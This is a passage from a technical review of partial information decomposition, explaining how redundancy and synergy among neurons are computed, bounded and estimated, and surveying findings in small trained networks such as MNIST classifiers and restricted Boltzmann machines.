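After computing the redundancies, one still has to subtract them from each other to get the atoms. Jansma and colleagues describe how dit, a well-known software package, builds all the antichains, works out which lie below which, computes the redundancies, and then solves for the atoms from the bottom of the lattice upwards. Ordering the antichains means comparing every pair, which takes about 57 million comparisons for five sources and 61 trillion for six. Jansma and colleagues say this procedure had been feasible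 in practice only for up to three sources. Ehrlich and colleagues had already handled more than three with their own software for *I*<sub>sx</sub>.

The fast Möbius transform removes the need to build the lattice. It uses the closed formula mentioned earlier, which gives the coefficient for any two antichains from those two alone. The coefficients depend only on the number of sources, so one table for each number of sources works for every network and redundancy measure. Each atom is then a sum of redundancies weighted by these coefficients.

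Calculating the table for five sources took less than an hour on a standard laptop. Only about 0.5% of its entries are nonzero, so it fits in under 400 kilobytes, small enough to include in a software package. Using the table, Jansma and colleagues computed all 7,579 atoms for a set of brain data in under a minute. But they estimate that the table for six sources would take up more than 400 gigabytes.

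The method helps even more with integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which extends PID to the information that the parts of a system carry about their joint future. ΦID divides the target as well as the sources, which squares the number of atoms to 16 for two variables, 324 for three and 27,556 for four. Earlier calculations had stopped at two variables, but Jansma and colleagues decomposed four to analyse four-part music by Bach and Corelli.

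These gains in speed don't change how many redundancies one has to compute or how many samples each requires. Analyzing more than five neurons means giving up part of the decomposition.

### Subsampling

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to pick a few neurons at random and decompose only their information. Ehrlich and colleagues tried this on a layer of ten neurons, drawing 26 random selections of five in each of 20 trained networks, and the results varied widely. Their main objection to sampling is that the representational complexity *C* of a sample, the average number of neurons one must read together, can be lower or higher than that of the whole layer.

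The *C* of a sample can be too low because a sample of five neurons can't reveal synergy among six. The same problem occurs when we sample three neurons from a layer of four. Suppose neurons 1, 2 and 3 encode one bit as their parity, and neuron 4 holds a second, independent bit. Half of the information requires three neurons and the other half requires one, so the layer's *C* is 2 if we count the bits separately. A sample of neuron 4 and two of the parity neurons reveals only the second bit, so its *C* is 1.

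The value of *C* from a subsample can be too high because an unsampled neuron may carry on its own information that the sampled neurons carry only together. In the earlier three-neuron network with the bits *A* and *B*, leaving out neuron 3 raised *C* from 1 to 1.5. Averaging over many samples doesn't remove the error. The other two pairs in that network have a *C* of 1, so the average over all three pairs is 1.17, which is still too high. A subsample therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value.

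A small random sample of neurons from a wide layer will also almost always miss any particular combination. For example, if a feature is the XOR of two neurons in a layer of 4,096, a random sample of five neurons will include both about once in 840,000 draws.

### Grouping neurons

Grouping keeps every neuron but treats several of them as one source. For example, ten neurons become five pairs, and the state of a pair is the combined state of its two neurons. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if each group contains *d* neurons, then

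$$C_{\text{grouped}} \;\le\; C \;\le\; d\, C_{\text{grouped}} .$$

If a piece of information is available from *k* neurons, those neurons belong to at most *k* groups, so reading *k* groups is enough. If it is available from *j* groups, those groups contain *jd* neurons, so reading *jd* neurons is enough. The bounds therefore hold for every atom, and so also for *C*, which is an average over the atoms.

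An XOR of two neurons shows that *C* can reach either limit. If both neurons are in the same pair, that pair alone determines the bit, so *C*<sub>grouped</sub> is 1 and the true value of *C* is 2, the upper limit. If they are in different pairs, *C*<sub>grouped</sub> is also 2, so *C* is at the lower limit. Since every grouping gives a valid lower bound, one can try several groupings and keep the highest bound.

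The step from single atoms to their average assumes that no atom is negative. Atoms may be negative under *I*<sub>sx</sub>, the measure that Ehrlich and colleagues use, so their proof doesn't guarantee the bounds for that measure. The proof does cover *I*<sub>min</sub> and MMI.

With pairs, the bounds are informative. If *C*<sub>grouped</sub> is 1.2, *C* is between 1.2 and 2.4. But if a layer of 5,000 neurons is split into five groups of 1,000, *C*<sub>grouped</sub> lies between 1 and 5 whichever neurons go in each group, so the lower bound on *C* can never exceed 5. If *C*<sub>grouped</sub> is again 1.2, *C* is between 1.2 and 1,200, and we learn almost nothing about how many neurons one has to read. Ehrlich and colleagues call the bounds impractically loose for large networks.

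Grouping also doesn't reduce the number of joint states. Ten neurons with four levels each have 4¹⁰ joint states, about a million, and grouping them into five pairs with sixteen levels each gives 16⁵, the same number. The lattice shrinks to 7,579 atoms, but the amount of data needed stays the same.

The most extreme grouping compares one neuron with all the others merged into a single source, which takes one two-source decomposition per neuron. Van Santen and colleagues show that MMI largely predetermines the result, because it never assigns unique information to the less informative source, which here is usually the single neuron. Whatever that neuron adds to the others therefore counts as synergy, even if no other neuron carries that information. In their example, where the target is a noisy weighted sum of two correlated sources, MMI counts 0.107 bits, 17% of the total, as synergy, while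 another non-negative decomposition assigns the same 0.107 bits to one source as unique information.

### Sweeps over pairs and triples

Another approach is to decompose many small groups and combine the results. A transformer with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. At one millisecond per decomposition, all the pairs take about nine minutes and all the triples about two days. The 45.5 billion groups of four would take more than a year. Pairs also have fewer joint states than larger groups, so they need fewer samples.

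The drawback is that a pairwise sweep detects only synergy between two sources, as Riedl and Rosas point out about work on attention heads. Consider three independent binary neurons and a target that is 1 when an odd number of them are on. The information about the target is:

| Neurons read | Information about the target |
|---|---|
| Any single neuron | 0 bits |
| Any pair | 0 bits |
| All three | 1 bit |

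If neurons 1 and 2 are both on, the target is 1 when neuron 3 is on and 0 when it is off, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The target is also equally likely to be 0 or 1 for every other state of any pair. A pairwise sweep therefore finds no information in any of the three pairs, and hence no synergy, although the three neurons together determine the target completely. More data would not help, and examining only triples that contain a promising pair would miss the code because no pair looks promising. A sweep over all triples finds this three-neuron parity but misses the parity of four neurons for the same reason.

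Ehrlich and colleagues criticise earlier work on pairs of neurons for this reason. Calculating *C* would show how much of the information requires larger groups, and so whether a pairwise analysis is adequate, but it requires the full decomposition that the sweep was meant to avoid.

Sweeps can also count the same information several times. In an example from the paper that introduced *I*<sub>sx</sub>, the target is the XOR of neurons 1 and 2, and neuron 3 is a copy of neuron 1. With BROJA or MMI, the pairs {1,2} and {2,3} each have 1 bit of synergy, which adds up to 2 bits, but the target has only 1. In the full decomposition with *I*<sub>min</sub> or MMI, the bit appears once, in the atom {1,2}{2,3}. With a hundred copies of neuron 1, the pairwise total would be 101 bits, so a high total can come from one synergistic relation that the network repeats many times.

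### Computing only some of the atoms

*Quantum Partial Information Decompositions, an Operational Order on Ensembles* (2026) notes exceptions to the general difficulty when most atoms are zero or when only atoms near the bottom of the lattice matter. Computing the bottom atom requires no subtraction, and computing the atom for information that every neuron except neuron 1 provides requires one. Atoms like these describe how widely a network copies information, and they contain no synergy.

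MMI is an example of the other exception. Van Santen and colleagues prove that all its nonzero atoms lie on a single chain in the lattice. If we sort the groups of neurons by how much information they carry, each step from one value to the next becomes one atom, labelled by the smallest groups that reach the higher value. There are therefore at most as many nonzero atoms as groups, so five neurons have at most 31 nonzero atoms out of 7,579.

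This affects how to interpret the brain study by Jansma and colleagues, which used MMI with five frequency bands of electrical activity as the sources. At most 31 atoms could have been nonzero, and at most five atoms on such a chain can consist of single bands only. In the study, 27 atoms exceeded the 95th percentile of a null model, so at least 22 of them had to include a group of two or more bands, whatever the data. Jansma and colleagues found that 26 did, and they take this as a sign of pervasive synergy.

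The same result gives a short formula for *C* under MMI. Let *M*<sub>*k*</sub> be the most information that any *k* neurons carry about the target, with *M*₀ = 0. Then

$$C_{\mathrm{MMI}} = \frac{1}{M_n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} k\,(M_k - M_{k-1}) .$$

The calculation no longer uses the lattice, although finding the best group of each size can still require checking every group, about a million for 20 neurons. The formula also shows how MMI's treatment of the two-bit copy gets worse with more neurons. If each of 100 neurons holds an independent bit and the target consists of all 100 bits, *M*<sub>*k*</sub> is *k* bits and *C* is 50.5 instead of 1.

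At the top of the lattice is the synergy that requires every neuron. Jansma and colleagues show that one can calculate this atom from the redundancies between groups that each leave out one neuron. Writing *I*<sub>12</sub> for the information in neurons 1 and 2 together, and so on, the atom for three neurons is

$$\begin{aligned}
\Pi(\{1,2,3\}) ={}& I_{123} - I_{12} - I_{13} - I_{23}\\
&+ I_\cap(\{1,2\}\{1,3\}) + I_\cap(\{1,2\}\{2,3\}) + I_\cap(\{1,3\}\{2,3\})\\
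&- I_\cap(\{1,2\}\{1,3\}\{2,3\}) .
\end{aligned}$$

For the parity code, only the first term is nonzero under *I*<sub>min</sub> or MMI, so the atom is 1 bit. The number of terms doubles with each added neuron, so ten neurons require 1,024.

This greatly reduces the computation, but the atom is rarely useful in a wide layer. For any non-negative measure, the atom cannot exceed the information lost by deleting any one neuron. It is therefore zero if even one neuron can be deleted without losing information, however much synergy exists among the rest.

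Ehrlich and colleagues suggest computing the total synergy of each degree directly, which would give one number for each group size instead of millions of atoms. They point to work by Rosas and colleagues that defines synergy without first defining redundancy. Riedl and Rosas explain the idea in terms of privacy, as the most information a signal computed from all the neurons can reveal about the target while revealing nothing about certain groups. If the target is the XOR of two neurons, the signal can be the XOR itself, which is independent of each neuron on its own and gives the whole bit.

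One can calculate such quantities individually, but they are not PID atoms in the strict sense, because they do not add up to the mutual information of each group of neurons. The algorithm that Riedl and Rosas describe avoids the Dedekind numbers, but the number of joint states still limits it. It has to list the corners of a geometric region with one coordinate for every joint state that occurs, or up to 32,768 coordinates for five eight-level neurons.

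## Summary measures that avoid the full decomposition

For two neurons, synergy minus redundancy does not depend on the redundancy measure. The same is true of some weighted sums of atoms for larger groups. In *Shannon invariants*, Gutknecht and colleagues give that name to any such sum that can be calculated from entropies alone. Calculating these sums requires neither a redundancy measure nor a lattice, and the number of entropies grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. However, the sums replace the individual atoms with a few averages, and very different codes can have the same averages.

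### The redundancy-synergy index

The redundancy-synergy index (RSI), which Chechik and colleagues introduced in neuroscience, extends the two-neuron difference to any number of neurons:

$$\mathrm{RSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(S;R_i) - I(S;R_1,\dots,R_n).$$

The index is positive if many neurons carry the same information, because the sum of the information from each neuron then exceeds the total. It is negative if the information appears only when several neurons are read together.

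Gutknecht and colleagues worked out the weight the index gives each atom. An atom that *k* single neurons each provide appears *k* times in the sum and once in the total, so its weight is *k* − 1. An atom that no single neuron provides has a weight of −1, however many neurons it requires. The index therefore equals *n* − 1 for *n* copies of a bit, but only −1 for the parity of *n* neurons. Suppose a layer holds one bit in ten copies and eight other bits as separate XORs. Its index is 9 − 8 = +1, which suggests a mostly redundant layer, although eight of its nine bits are synergistic.

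Riedl and Rosas describe the same weakness in a test for emergence. The test takes the information a system-level variable carries about its own future and subtracts the information each part carries about that future. Redundancy among the parts can make the score negative even when synergy is present.

Rosas, Mediano and Gastpar (2024), in *Characterising directed and undirected metrics of high-order interdependence*, interpret the index as a comparison between two statistical models of the data. In the copying model, the neurons are independent of each other once the target is known. In the combining model, the neurons are independent when the target is unknown, and the target can depend on all of them. With unlimited data, the index is how much better the best copying model fits than the best combining model, in bits per sample.

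### Degrees of redundancy and vulnerability

Dividing by the total information gives averages that are easier to compare between layers. The degree of redundancy of an atom is the number of single neurons that each provide its information alone. Its degree of vulnerability is the number of neurons that appear in every group of its label, since the information is unavailable without them. For example, {1}{2,3} has a degree of redundancy of 1 and a degree of vulnerability of 0. The atom {1,2}{1,3} has a degree of redundancy of 0 and a degree of vulnerability of 1, because only neuron 1 appears in both groups.

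With each atom weighted by its share of the information, the averages are

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(S;R_i)}{I(S;R_1,\dots,R_n)},
\qquad
\bar v = \frac{\sum_j I(S;R_j\,|\,R_{-j})}{I(S;R_1,\dots,R_n)},$$

where *R*<sub>−*j*</sub> stands for all the neurons except neuron *j*.

Both formulas come from counting atoms. The information in neuron *i* is the sum of all atoms that neuron *i* provides by itself. Summing this over all neurons counts each atom once for every neuron that provides it alone, and that count is the atom's degree of redundancy. The conditional information *I*(*S*;*R*<sub>*j*</sub>|*R*<sub>−*j*</sub>) is what deleting neuron *j* would lose, so it is the sum of all atoms that no group without neuron *j* provides. Summing this over all neurons counts each atom once for every neuron whose deletion would lose it.

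For the parity of *n* neurons, each neuron alone carries 0 bits and deleting any one loses the whole bit, so the averages are 0 and *n*. For *n* copies, each neuron alone carries the whole bit and deleting one loses nothing, so the averages are *n* and 0. This table adds three other codes.

| Code | Total information (bits) | Average degree of redundancy | Average degree of vulnerability | RSI (bits) |
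|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* copies of a bit | 1 | *n* | 0 | *n* − 1 |
| Parity of *n* neurons | 1 | 0 | *n* | −1 |
| *n* independent bits, one per neuron | *n* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One-hot code for 4 values | 2 | 1.62 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Secret that any 2 of 3 neurons reveal | 1.58 | 0 | 0 | −1.58 |

The bottom row is the earlier code modulo 3, which is synergistic but survives the loss of any one neuron. This combination is impossible with only two neurons, because the two averages always add up to 2, so each determines the other. With three or more neurons, they measure different things. The one-hot code also has zero vulnerability, since the remaining three neurons are all off exactly when the deleted one is on.

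The averages are the same under every redundancy measure, even one with negative atoms, but representational complexity depends on the measure. For the XOR of two binary neurons, the *I*<sub>sx</sub> atoms listed earlier give an average degree of redundancy of 2 × (−0.585) + 0.585 + 0.585 = 0 and an average vulnerability of 0.585 + 0.585 + 2 × 0.415 = 2, matching the formulas.

Gutknecht and colleagues also derive limits on the atoms, assuming none is negative. At least a fraction 1 − *r̄* of the information must be unavailable from any single neuron, so an average degree of redundancy of 0.4 implies at least 60% synergy. At least a fraction 1 − *v̄* must remain available after losing any one neuron. Averages above 1 are harder to interpret. The share of information that more than one neuron provides is at least (*r̄* − 1)/(*n* − 1). An *r̄* of 3 therefore guarantees 50% for five neurons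 but only 0.4% for 500, because a little information copied in every neuron can produce the same average.

### The O-information

The redundancy-synergy index and the two degrees require a target. The O-information does not, and treats all variables alike. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, define it as the difference between two ways of measuring how strongly a group of variables depend on each other. The total correlation is the sum of the single entropies minus the joint entropy. The dual total correlation is the part of the joint entropy that remains after subtracting, for each variable, the uncertainty that all the others leave about it. Their difference simplifies to

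$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(X_1,\dots,X_n) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[H(X_j) - H(X_{-j})\bigr].$$

For three copies of a fair bit, each variable, each pair and the whole triple have an entropy of 1 bit, so Ω = 1 + 3 × (1 − 1) = +1. For two independent fair bits and their XOR, each variable has an entropy of 1 bit, while each pair and the whole triple have 2 bits, so Ω = 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1. The copies have 2 bits of total correlation and 1 bit of dual total correlation, while the XOR triple has 1 bit of total correlation and 2 bits of dual total correlation.

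The O-information of *n* binary variables ranges from 2 − *n*, reached only by a parity code, to *n* − 2, reached only by *n* copies of one bit. Interaction information, an older measure, alternates between −1 and +1 for parity codes as *n* grows. But an O-information near an extreme can still be consistent with many different dependency structures. For example, if 100 binary neurons have an O-information of −90, close to the minimum of −98, two of them can still be exact copies of each other.

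For two neurons and a target, the O-information of the three variables equals the redundancy-synergy index, but with more neurons the two generally differ. Rosas and colleagues show that the index equals the O-information of the neurons and target together, minus the O-information of the neurons given the target. If the target is the parity of three neurons, the O-information of the four variables is −2. Once the target is known, the neurons still form a parity code, with an O-information of −1, so the index is −2 − (−1) = −1.

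The O-information therefore depends heavily on whether it includes the target. Without the target, the three neurons in this example are independent and their O-information is 0. A strongly negative value for a group of neurons may also be unrelated to the class label or any other property of interest. *Higher-Order Mutual Information Reveals Synergistic Sub-Networks for Multi-Neuron Importance* nevertheless uses the O-information to look for important groups of neurons in a trained classifier.

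### Different codes with the same averages

When two groups of variables are independent, their O-informations add up. An XOR triple beside a copied triple therefore has an O-information of −1 + 1 = 0, the same as six independent variables. Three separate pairs also give 0, however strongly each pair is correlated. Rosas and colleagues point out that redundancy and synergy can also coexist within the same variables, so dividing the system into parts will not always separate them.

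The degrees of redundancy and vulnerability can also fail to distinguish layers that encode information differently. In the mixed layer in the table below, neurons 1 and 2 encode one bit as an XOR, and neurons 3 and 4 each hold a copy of another bit. In the separate layer, neurons 1 and 2 each hold one bit, and neurons 3 and 4 never change.

| | Mixed layer | Separate layer |
|---|---|---|
| Information in neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 alone | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
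| Loss from deleting neuron 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Total information | 2 | 2 |
| Average degree of redundancy | 1 | 1 |
| Average degree of vulnerability | 1 | 1 |

Half of the information in the mixed layer is synergistic, compared with none in the separate layer. The two layers have the same average because the duplicated bit exactly offsets the XOR. An average of 1 is therefore no evidence that each neuron carries distinct information.

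Averaging causes the problem in this case, because the individual entries already differ. Neurons 1 and 2 of the mixed layer carry no information alone, but deleting either one loses one bit. A researcher who keeps the 2*n* separate numbers can therefore find some neurons that take part in a synergistic code without computing anything more. The method fails if another neuron holds a copy of the XOR bit, because then deleting any single neuron loses no information.

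### Differences between group sizes

Another way to recover some of the detail is to compare groups of different sizes. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2021), in *Discovering Higher-Order Interactions Through Neural Information Decomposition*, split the total correlation in this way. If *h*<sub>*k*</sub> is the average entropy of all groups of *k* variables, their starting point is

$$T_k = \frac{n}{k}\,h_k - H(X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

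*T*₁ is the total correlation and *T*<sub>*n*</sub> is zero. *T*<sub>*k*</sub> never increases with *k*, so its decreases from one *k* to the next divide the total correlation into non-negative parts. For the XOR triple, the decrease is 0 bits from single variables to pairs and 1 bit from pairs to the triple. For three copies, the decreases are 1.5 and 0.5 bits. A positive decrease at size three therefore doesn't prove that the variables have an XOR-like relationship.

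Reing and colleagues also extend the idea to directed differences, which measure the information that neurons provide about a target. A simple version takes the average information about the target in groups of *k* neurons and subtracts the average in groups of *k* − 1. These differences are never negative and add up to the total information. For *k* = 1, 2 and 3, they are 0, 0 and 1 bit when the target is the parity of three neurons, and 1, 0 and 0 bits when each neuron is a copy of the target.

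Averaging can make the directed differences misleading too. If one neuron out of 100 holds a bit and the others hold nothing, a random group of *k* neurons includes the informative one with probability *k*/100. Every directed difference up to groups of 100 is then 0.01 bits, even though a single neuron is enough to recover the bit. The mixed and separate layers also have identical differences of 0.5 bits at every size. They differ in the most information that any group of a given size carries, which for groups of one to four neurons is 1, 1, 2 and 2 bits in the mixed layer and 1, 2, 2 and 2 bits in the separate one. These maxima don't require a redundancy measure either, but finding them requires searching through the groups.

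The averages also take a lot of computation because there are so many groups. Reing and colleagues warn that a random selection of groups can severely underestimate the information at a given size. They instead train a neural network that builds a summary one variable at a time and uses it to predict the variable left out. The result is a lower bound, so a low value may only mean that the network failed to learn the relation. This is a risk with synergy. In their tests on parity codes with 15 and 20 variables, none of the three recurrent networks they tried for comparison found the relation, despite roughly 100,000 samples.

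### Few terms, but many joint states

For 100 neurons, computing both degrees takes 201 mutual informations, one for each single neuron, one for each group that leaves out a neuron, and one for the whole layer. The O-information takes 201 entropies. Computing that many terms is easy, but 101 of them involve groups of 99 or 100 neurons. If each neuron has eight levels, the whole layer has 8¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁰. The summary measures avoid the rapid growth in the number of atoms, but they still face the full sampling problem because they need the joint information of the whole layer.

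Dividing by the total can hide the bias. In the earlier example of two eight-level neurons that respond at random, the bias with 1,000 samples was 0.045 bits for each neuron and 0.41 bits for the pair, which gives an estimated average degree of redundancy of 0.22. This would imply at least 78% synergy in neurons that carry no information. With 10,000 samples, all the biases are ten times smaller, but the ratio is still 0.22. An average degree of redundancy or vulnerability therefore means little unless it is reported with the bias-corrected total information.

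In wide layers, the calculated vulnerability can be zero however the layer encodes the label. Suppose the label is the parity of 100 binary neurons, each equally likely to be on or off, and a researcher records 60,000 images. Any 99 neurons have 2⁹⁹ possible patterns, so almost certainly no two images share one. In this dataset, the pattern of 99 neurons is therefore enough to identify the image and its label, and deleting the remaining neuron loses no information about the label. The calculated vulnerability is 0, although it would be 100 with unlimited images.

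Gutknecht and colleagues, like Ehrlich and colleagues, treat the training set as the whole population, so they would not regard such a zero as an estimation error. It would be correct for the training images but uninformative about the code. This may explain one of their results. In an autoencoder for images of faces, with a bottleneck of 128 units and the input image as the target, the vulnerability was zero in every layer to within numerical error. With eight levels per unit, the 127 units left after removing one can hold up to 381 bits, while identifying one of a million equally likely images takes only about 20. The zero might reflect a robust code, or it might only mean that the remaining units' activations are always enough to distinguish the training images. Shuffling each unit's activations separately among the images would destroy the code and help to decide between these explanations.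 If the vulnerability stayed at zero, the original result would not be informative about how the network encodes faces.

### Bias in the O-information

The O-information adds and subtracts entropies of groups of different sizes, and small samples bias these entropies by different amounts. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) warns that a bias too small to matter for the entropies themselves may still matter for the difference between them.

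Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, measured this bias for triples of variables. With 10,000 samples of three independent variables, each divided into 50 bins, the estimated O-information was −3.11 bits. The true value is 0 and the lowest possible value is −5.64, so the independent variables looked strongly synergistic. The three variables have 125,000 joint states and a joint entropy of 16.9 bits, but an estimate from 10,000 samples cannot exceed 13.3 bits. Each pair has only 2,500 joint states, so the pairwise entropies, which enter the O-information with the opposite sign, are estimated much more accurately.

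The bias is worst when the number of samples lies between the number of states of a pair and the number of states of the triple. With even fewer samples, the estimated pair entropies are also too low, and the errors partly cancel. Gehlen and colleagues caution against treating this as an improvement.

The bias goes the other way when one variable is the sum of two others modulo the number of bins, a generalisation of XOR. Any two of the three variables determine the third, so the pair and triple entropies are equally underestimated. The measure includes three pair entropies but only one triple entropy, so the net error makes the code look less synergistic than it is. Small samples therefore push the estimates for real synergy and independence toward each other, making the two harder to distinguish.

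Gehlen and colleagues derive a correction from the standard approximation for the bias of an entropy. For three independent variables with *K* levels each, it puts the bias at

$$-\frac{(K-1)^3}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

or about −0.25 bits for eight levels and 1,000 samples. In practice the number of joint states that can occur is unknown, so they count the states that do occur, which is too few in a small sample. In simulations with ten bins and 1,684 samples, the correction reduced the average estimate for independent triples from −0.377 to −0.142 bits. They conclude that a comparison with simulated independent variables is still necessary.

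They chose that sample size to match a Finnish health study, to which they also applied the method. Of the 20 most synergistic triples in the health data, 18 contained a variable that was a ratio involving other measurements. One measurement alone gives little information about such a ratio, so the synergy is real, but it comes from the variables' definitions. After they removed ratios, sums and means, the correction left the top five triples unchanged and replaced 14 of the top 50. Neural networks contain similar arithmetic. For instance, normalisation layers divide every activation by a number computed from all of them.

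### Software and the sizes it handles

Computing the O-information for one large group is fast, but the example with the two triples shows why researchers also want it for the smaller groups inside. *THOI* (Belloli, Mediano and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python library that computes it for many groups at once, on an ordinary processor or a graphics card. The library replaces each variable's values with Gaussian values in the same rank order, a method known as a Gaussian copula, and then calculates all entropies from a single covariance matrix.

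The THOI library computed the O-information of every group of 3 to 30 variables in a system of 30, about a billion groups, in 5.8 hours on a laptop with less than 3 gigabytes of memory. Belloli and colleagues estimate that three other libraries would have needed 2 days, 221 days and 17 years. At THOI's rate, all 11 billion triples in a layer of 4,096 neurons would take two to three days, and all groups of four would take about seven years.

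For larger systems, the library searches instead of checking every group. A greedy search starts from the best small groups and repeatedly adds whichever variable improves the result most. Simulated annealing makes random changes and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck. Belloli and colleagues tested both on 100 variables that formed two redundant systems, two synergistic systems and one independent system, each with 20 variables. They balanced the systems so that the O-information of the whole was exactly 0. Both methods found the hidden systems, but the greedy search needed about a hundred times as many attempts for synergy as for redundancy. The synergy in these systems depends on one variable that combines the others, so a group without it looks independent.

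The Gaussian copula is a more serious restriction for neural codes. Like the Gaussian formulas described earlier, it misses an XOR, so THOI would give the XOR triple an O-information of about 0 instead of −1. Belloli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss dependencies beyond covariances, and say that more flexible estimators would be slower. *SΩI* (Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi, 2024) presents one such estimator, which trains a neural network to learn how the probability density changes from point to point. For networks with a limited number of activation levels, Gutknecht and colleagues used nninfo, a Python package. Because it works with discrete activations, it can detect an XOR if the data cover enough of the joint states.

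## What has been found in small networks

Most studies that apply these measures to trained networks use layers of five to a few hundred neurons, and many use the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. These networks are far simpler than current models, but researchers can train them many times, analyse whole layers and delete neurons to see what happens. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2024.

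### How the parts change during training

In *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) trained 100 restricted Boltzmann machines on MNIST. A restricted Boltzmann machine is an older kind of generative network with a layer of visible units, for the pixels and the label, and a layer of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron is randomly on or off, with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of the visible units. Because the neurons are binary and random, their information is finite without binning or added noise.

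Each network had 20 hidden neurons. Tax and colleagues used *I*<sub>min</sub>, corrected by shuffling, to decompose the information that pairs of these neurons carried about the digit. Early in training, most of the information in a pair was redundant. Later, most of it was unique to one neuron or the other, which they describe as specialisation.

Two quantities that don't depend on a redundancy measure changed around the same time. The mutual information between hidden neurons rose, peaked and fell back almost to zero. The information that single neurons carry about the digit rose at first, but then about half of the neurons lost most of theirs while the rest kept gaining. The paper does not firmly explain this split. The shift towards unique information is unlikely to be an artefact of *I*<sub>min</sub>, because *I*<sub>min</sub> never gives less redundancy than BROJA and the pattern was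 the same with BROJA and with Ince's measure.

Tax and colleagues also compared fully trained networks with 20 to 500 hidden neurons. As the networks grew, the error rate fell from about 20% to about 5%, and the average information in a single neuron also fell. They also measured the share of a randomly chosen group's information that requires every neuron in the group. This share was about a fifth for pairs and around 1% or less for groups of twelve. For larger groups, the share peaked in larger networks, and they conclude that larger networks spread information over more neurons. But twelve neurons are a small sample of a 500-neuron layer, and small samples can overstate the synergy in the layer.

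Ehrlich and colleagues avoided this problem in their MNIST classifier, which has three successive layers of only five neurons, and each neuron has eight activation levels. They used the measure *I*<sub>sx</sub>, with all five neurons in a layer as the sources and the digit as the target. They trained 20 networks, which averaged 99.9% accuracy on the training images and 95.1% on the test images. Representational complexity *C*, the average number of neurons one must read together, fell during training in all three layers.

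They repeated the analysis on CIFAR10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, with ten convolutional networks that ended in small fully connected layers. Training accuracy was again 99.9%, but test accuracy was only 68.9%. In the two five-neuron layers, *C* stayed roughly level for about ten epochs (passes through the training data) and then fell to near its minimum of 1.

Ehrlich and colleagues tested whether *C* falls because the output layer has one neuron per class, a code for which *C* is exactly 1. They trained MNIST networks to output the digit in binary instead, a code for which *C* is 1.46. After a brief rise, *C* in the hidden layers fell below 1.46, so these layers were not simply matching the complexity of the output code.

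These results need not conflict with those from the Boltzmann machines, where synergy rose steadily throughout training, because synergy can grow in bits while *C* falls. The Boltzmann machine results give the absolute amount of synergy in pairs of neurons, and the total information in those pairs was also growing. *C* depends on shares of the total, and it covers groups of up to five.

### Test images and random labels

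Late in training, *C* was higher on the test images than on the training images. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that this difference could help in studying overfitting. The difference could also come from the bias towards synergy in small samples, because the test set is smaller.

The gap was much wider when they gave the images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. *C* peaked around epoch 200, as training accuracy rose, and then fell on the training images but stayed high on the test images. This experiment is weaker evidence about overfitting than it looks, because the test labels were random too. Nothing the network learned could help predict them, so the true information about them was zero and *C* was undefined. The value calculated from the test set describes only chance matches between activations and labels, which are easier to find in combinations of neurons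 than in single neurons.

### Tasks that require combining information

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, asked which tasks make a network more synergistic. They trained ten networks per setting, each with one or two hidden layers, usually of ten neurons. The sources were pairs of neurons, and the target was the joint state of the next layer rather than a label. They reported synergy and redundancy as shares of the mutual information. Their main measure was MMI, and they used *I*<sub>min</sub> as a check in most experiments.

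The simplest networks learned to copy one of two input bits or to compute their XOR. Proca and colleagues trained some of them with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks. This makes sense, since a network can't rely on a neuron that may be switched off at the next step.

The researchers then deleted neurons from the trained networks one at a time, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Deleting the most synergistic neurons first did more damage, especially in the XOR networks. With dropout, the copying networks could lose more than half of their neurons without failing, but the XOR networks remained sensitive to the loss of synergistic ones.

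However, the deletion result follows partly from how the measure is defined. With MMI, a pair's synergy is the smaller of the two information losses from removing either neuron. A neuron therefore scores highly if it carries information about the next layer that its partners lack. Deleting such a neuron should hurt performance whether that information is synergistic or unique.

In a second set of experiments, simulated agents in a 3D environment had to choose a direction based on the types of barrier around them. Synergy rose when agents moved from a task that used the XOR of two barriers to one that used the parity of three, even though they never fully mastered the harder task. Synergy did not rise when the rule stayed the same and only the distance to the reward increased, so more training on new tasks was not enough to raise it.

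The last experiments used recurrent networks, which keep an internal state from one time step to the next. The networks judged which of two stimuli was stronger. The stimuli arrived through one of two sets of inputs, called modalities. Proca and colleagues paired tasks that used the same modality or different ones, and trained the networks on the two tasks either one after the other or interleaved.

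The order of training made little difference for tasks in the same modality. For tasks in different modalities, networks trained on one task at a time partly forgot the first, and had lower accuracy and synergy than networks trained on interleaved tasks. The experiments used at most two tasks at once, so they show an effect of how different the tasks are but provide little evidence about the effect of the number of tasks.

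Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy supports the flexible combination of information from several modalities, but their choice of measure means that the observed pattern could also come from specialised neurons. Suppose one neuron encodes only modality 1, another encodes only modality 2, and the next layer receives both signals. As in the two-bit copy, MMI and *I*<sub>min</sub> both count half of the information as synergy, even though each neuron encodes only one modality. This apparent synergy disappears if the network stops encoding modality 1. Agreement between MMI and *I*<sub>min</sub> therefore doesn't show whether the neurons are specialised or encode both modalities jointly, but BROJA could distinguish the two cases.

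### Synergy and grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, used the O-information to look for signs that this improvement was coming. The O-information is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates.

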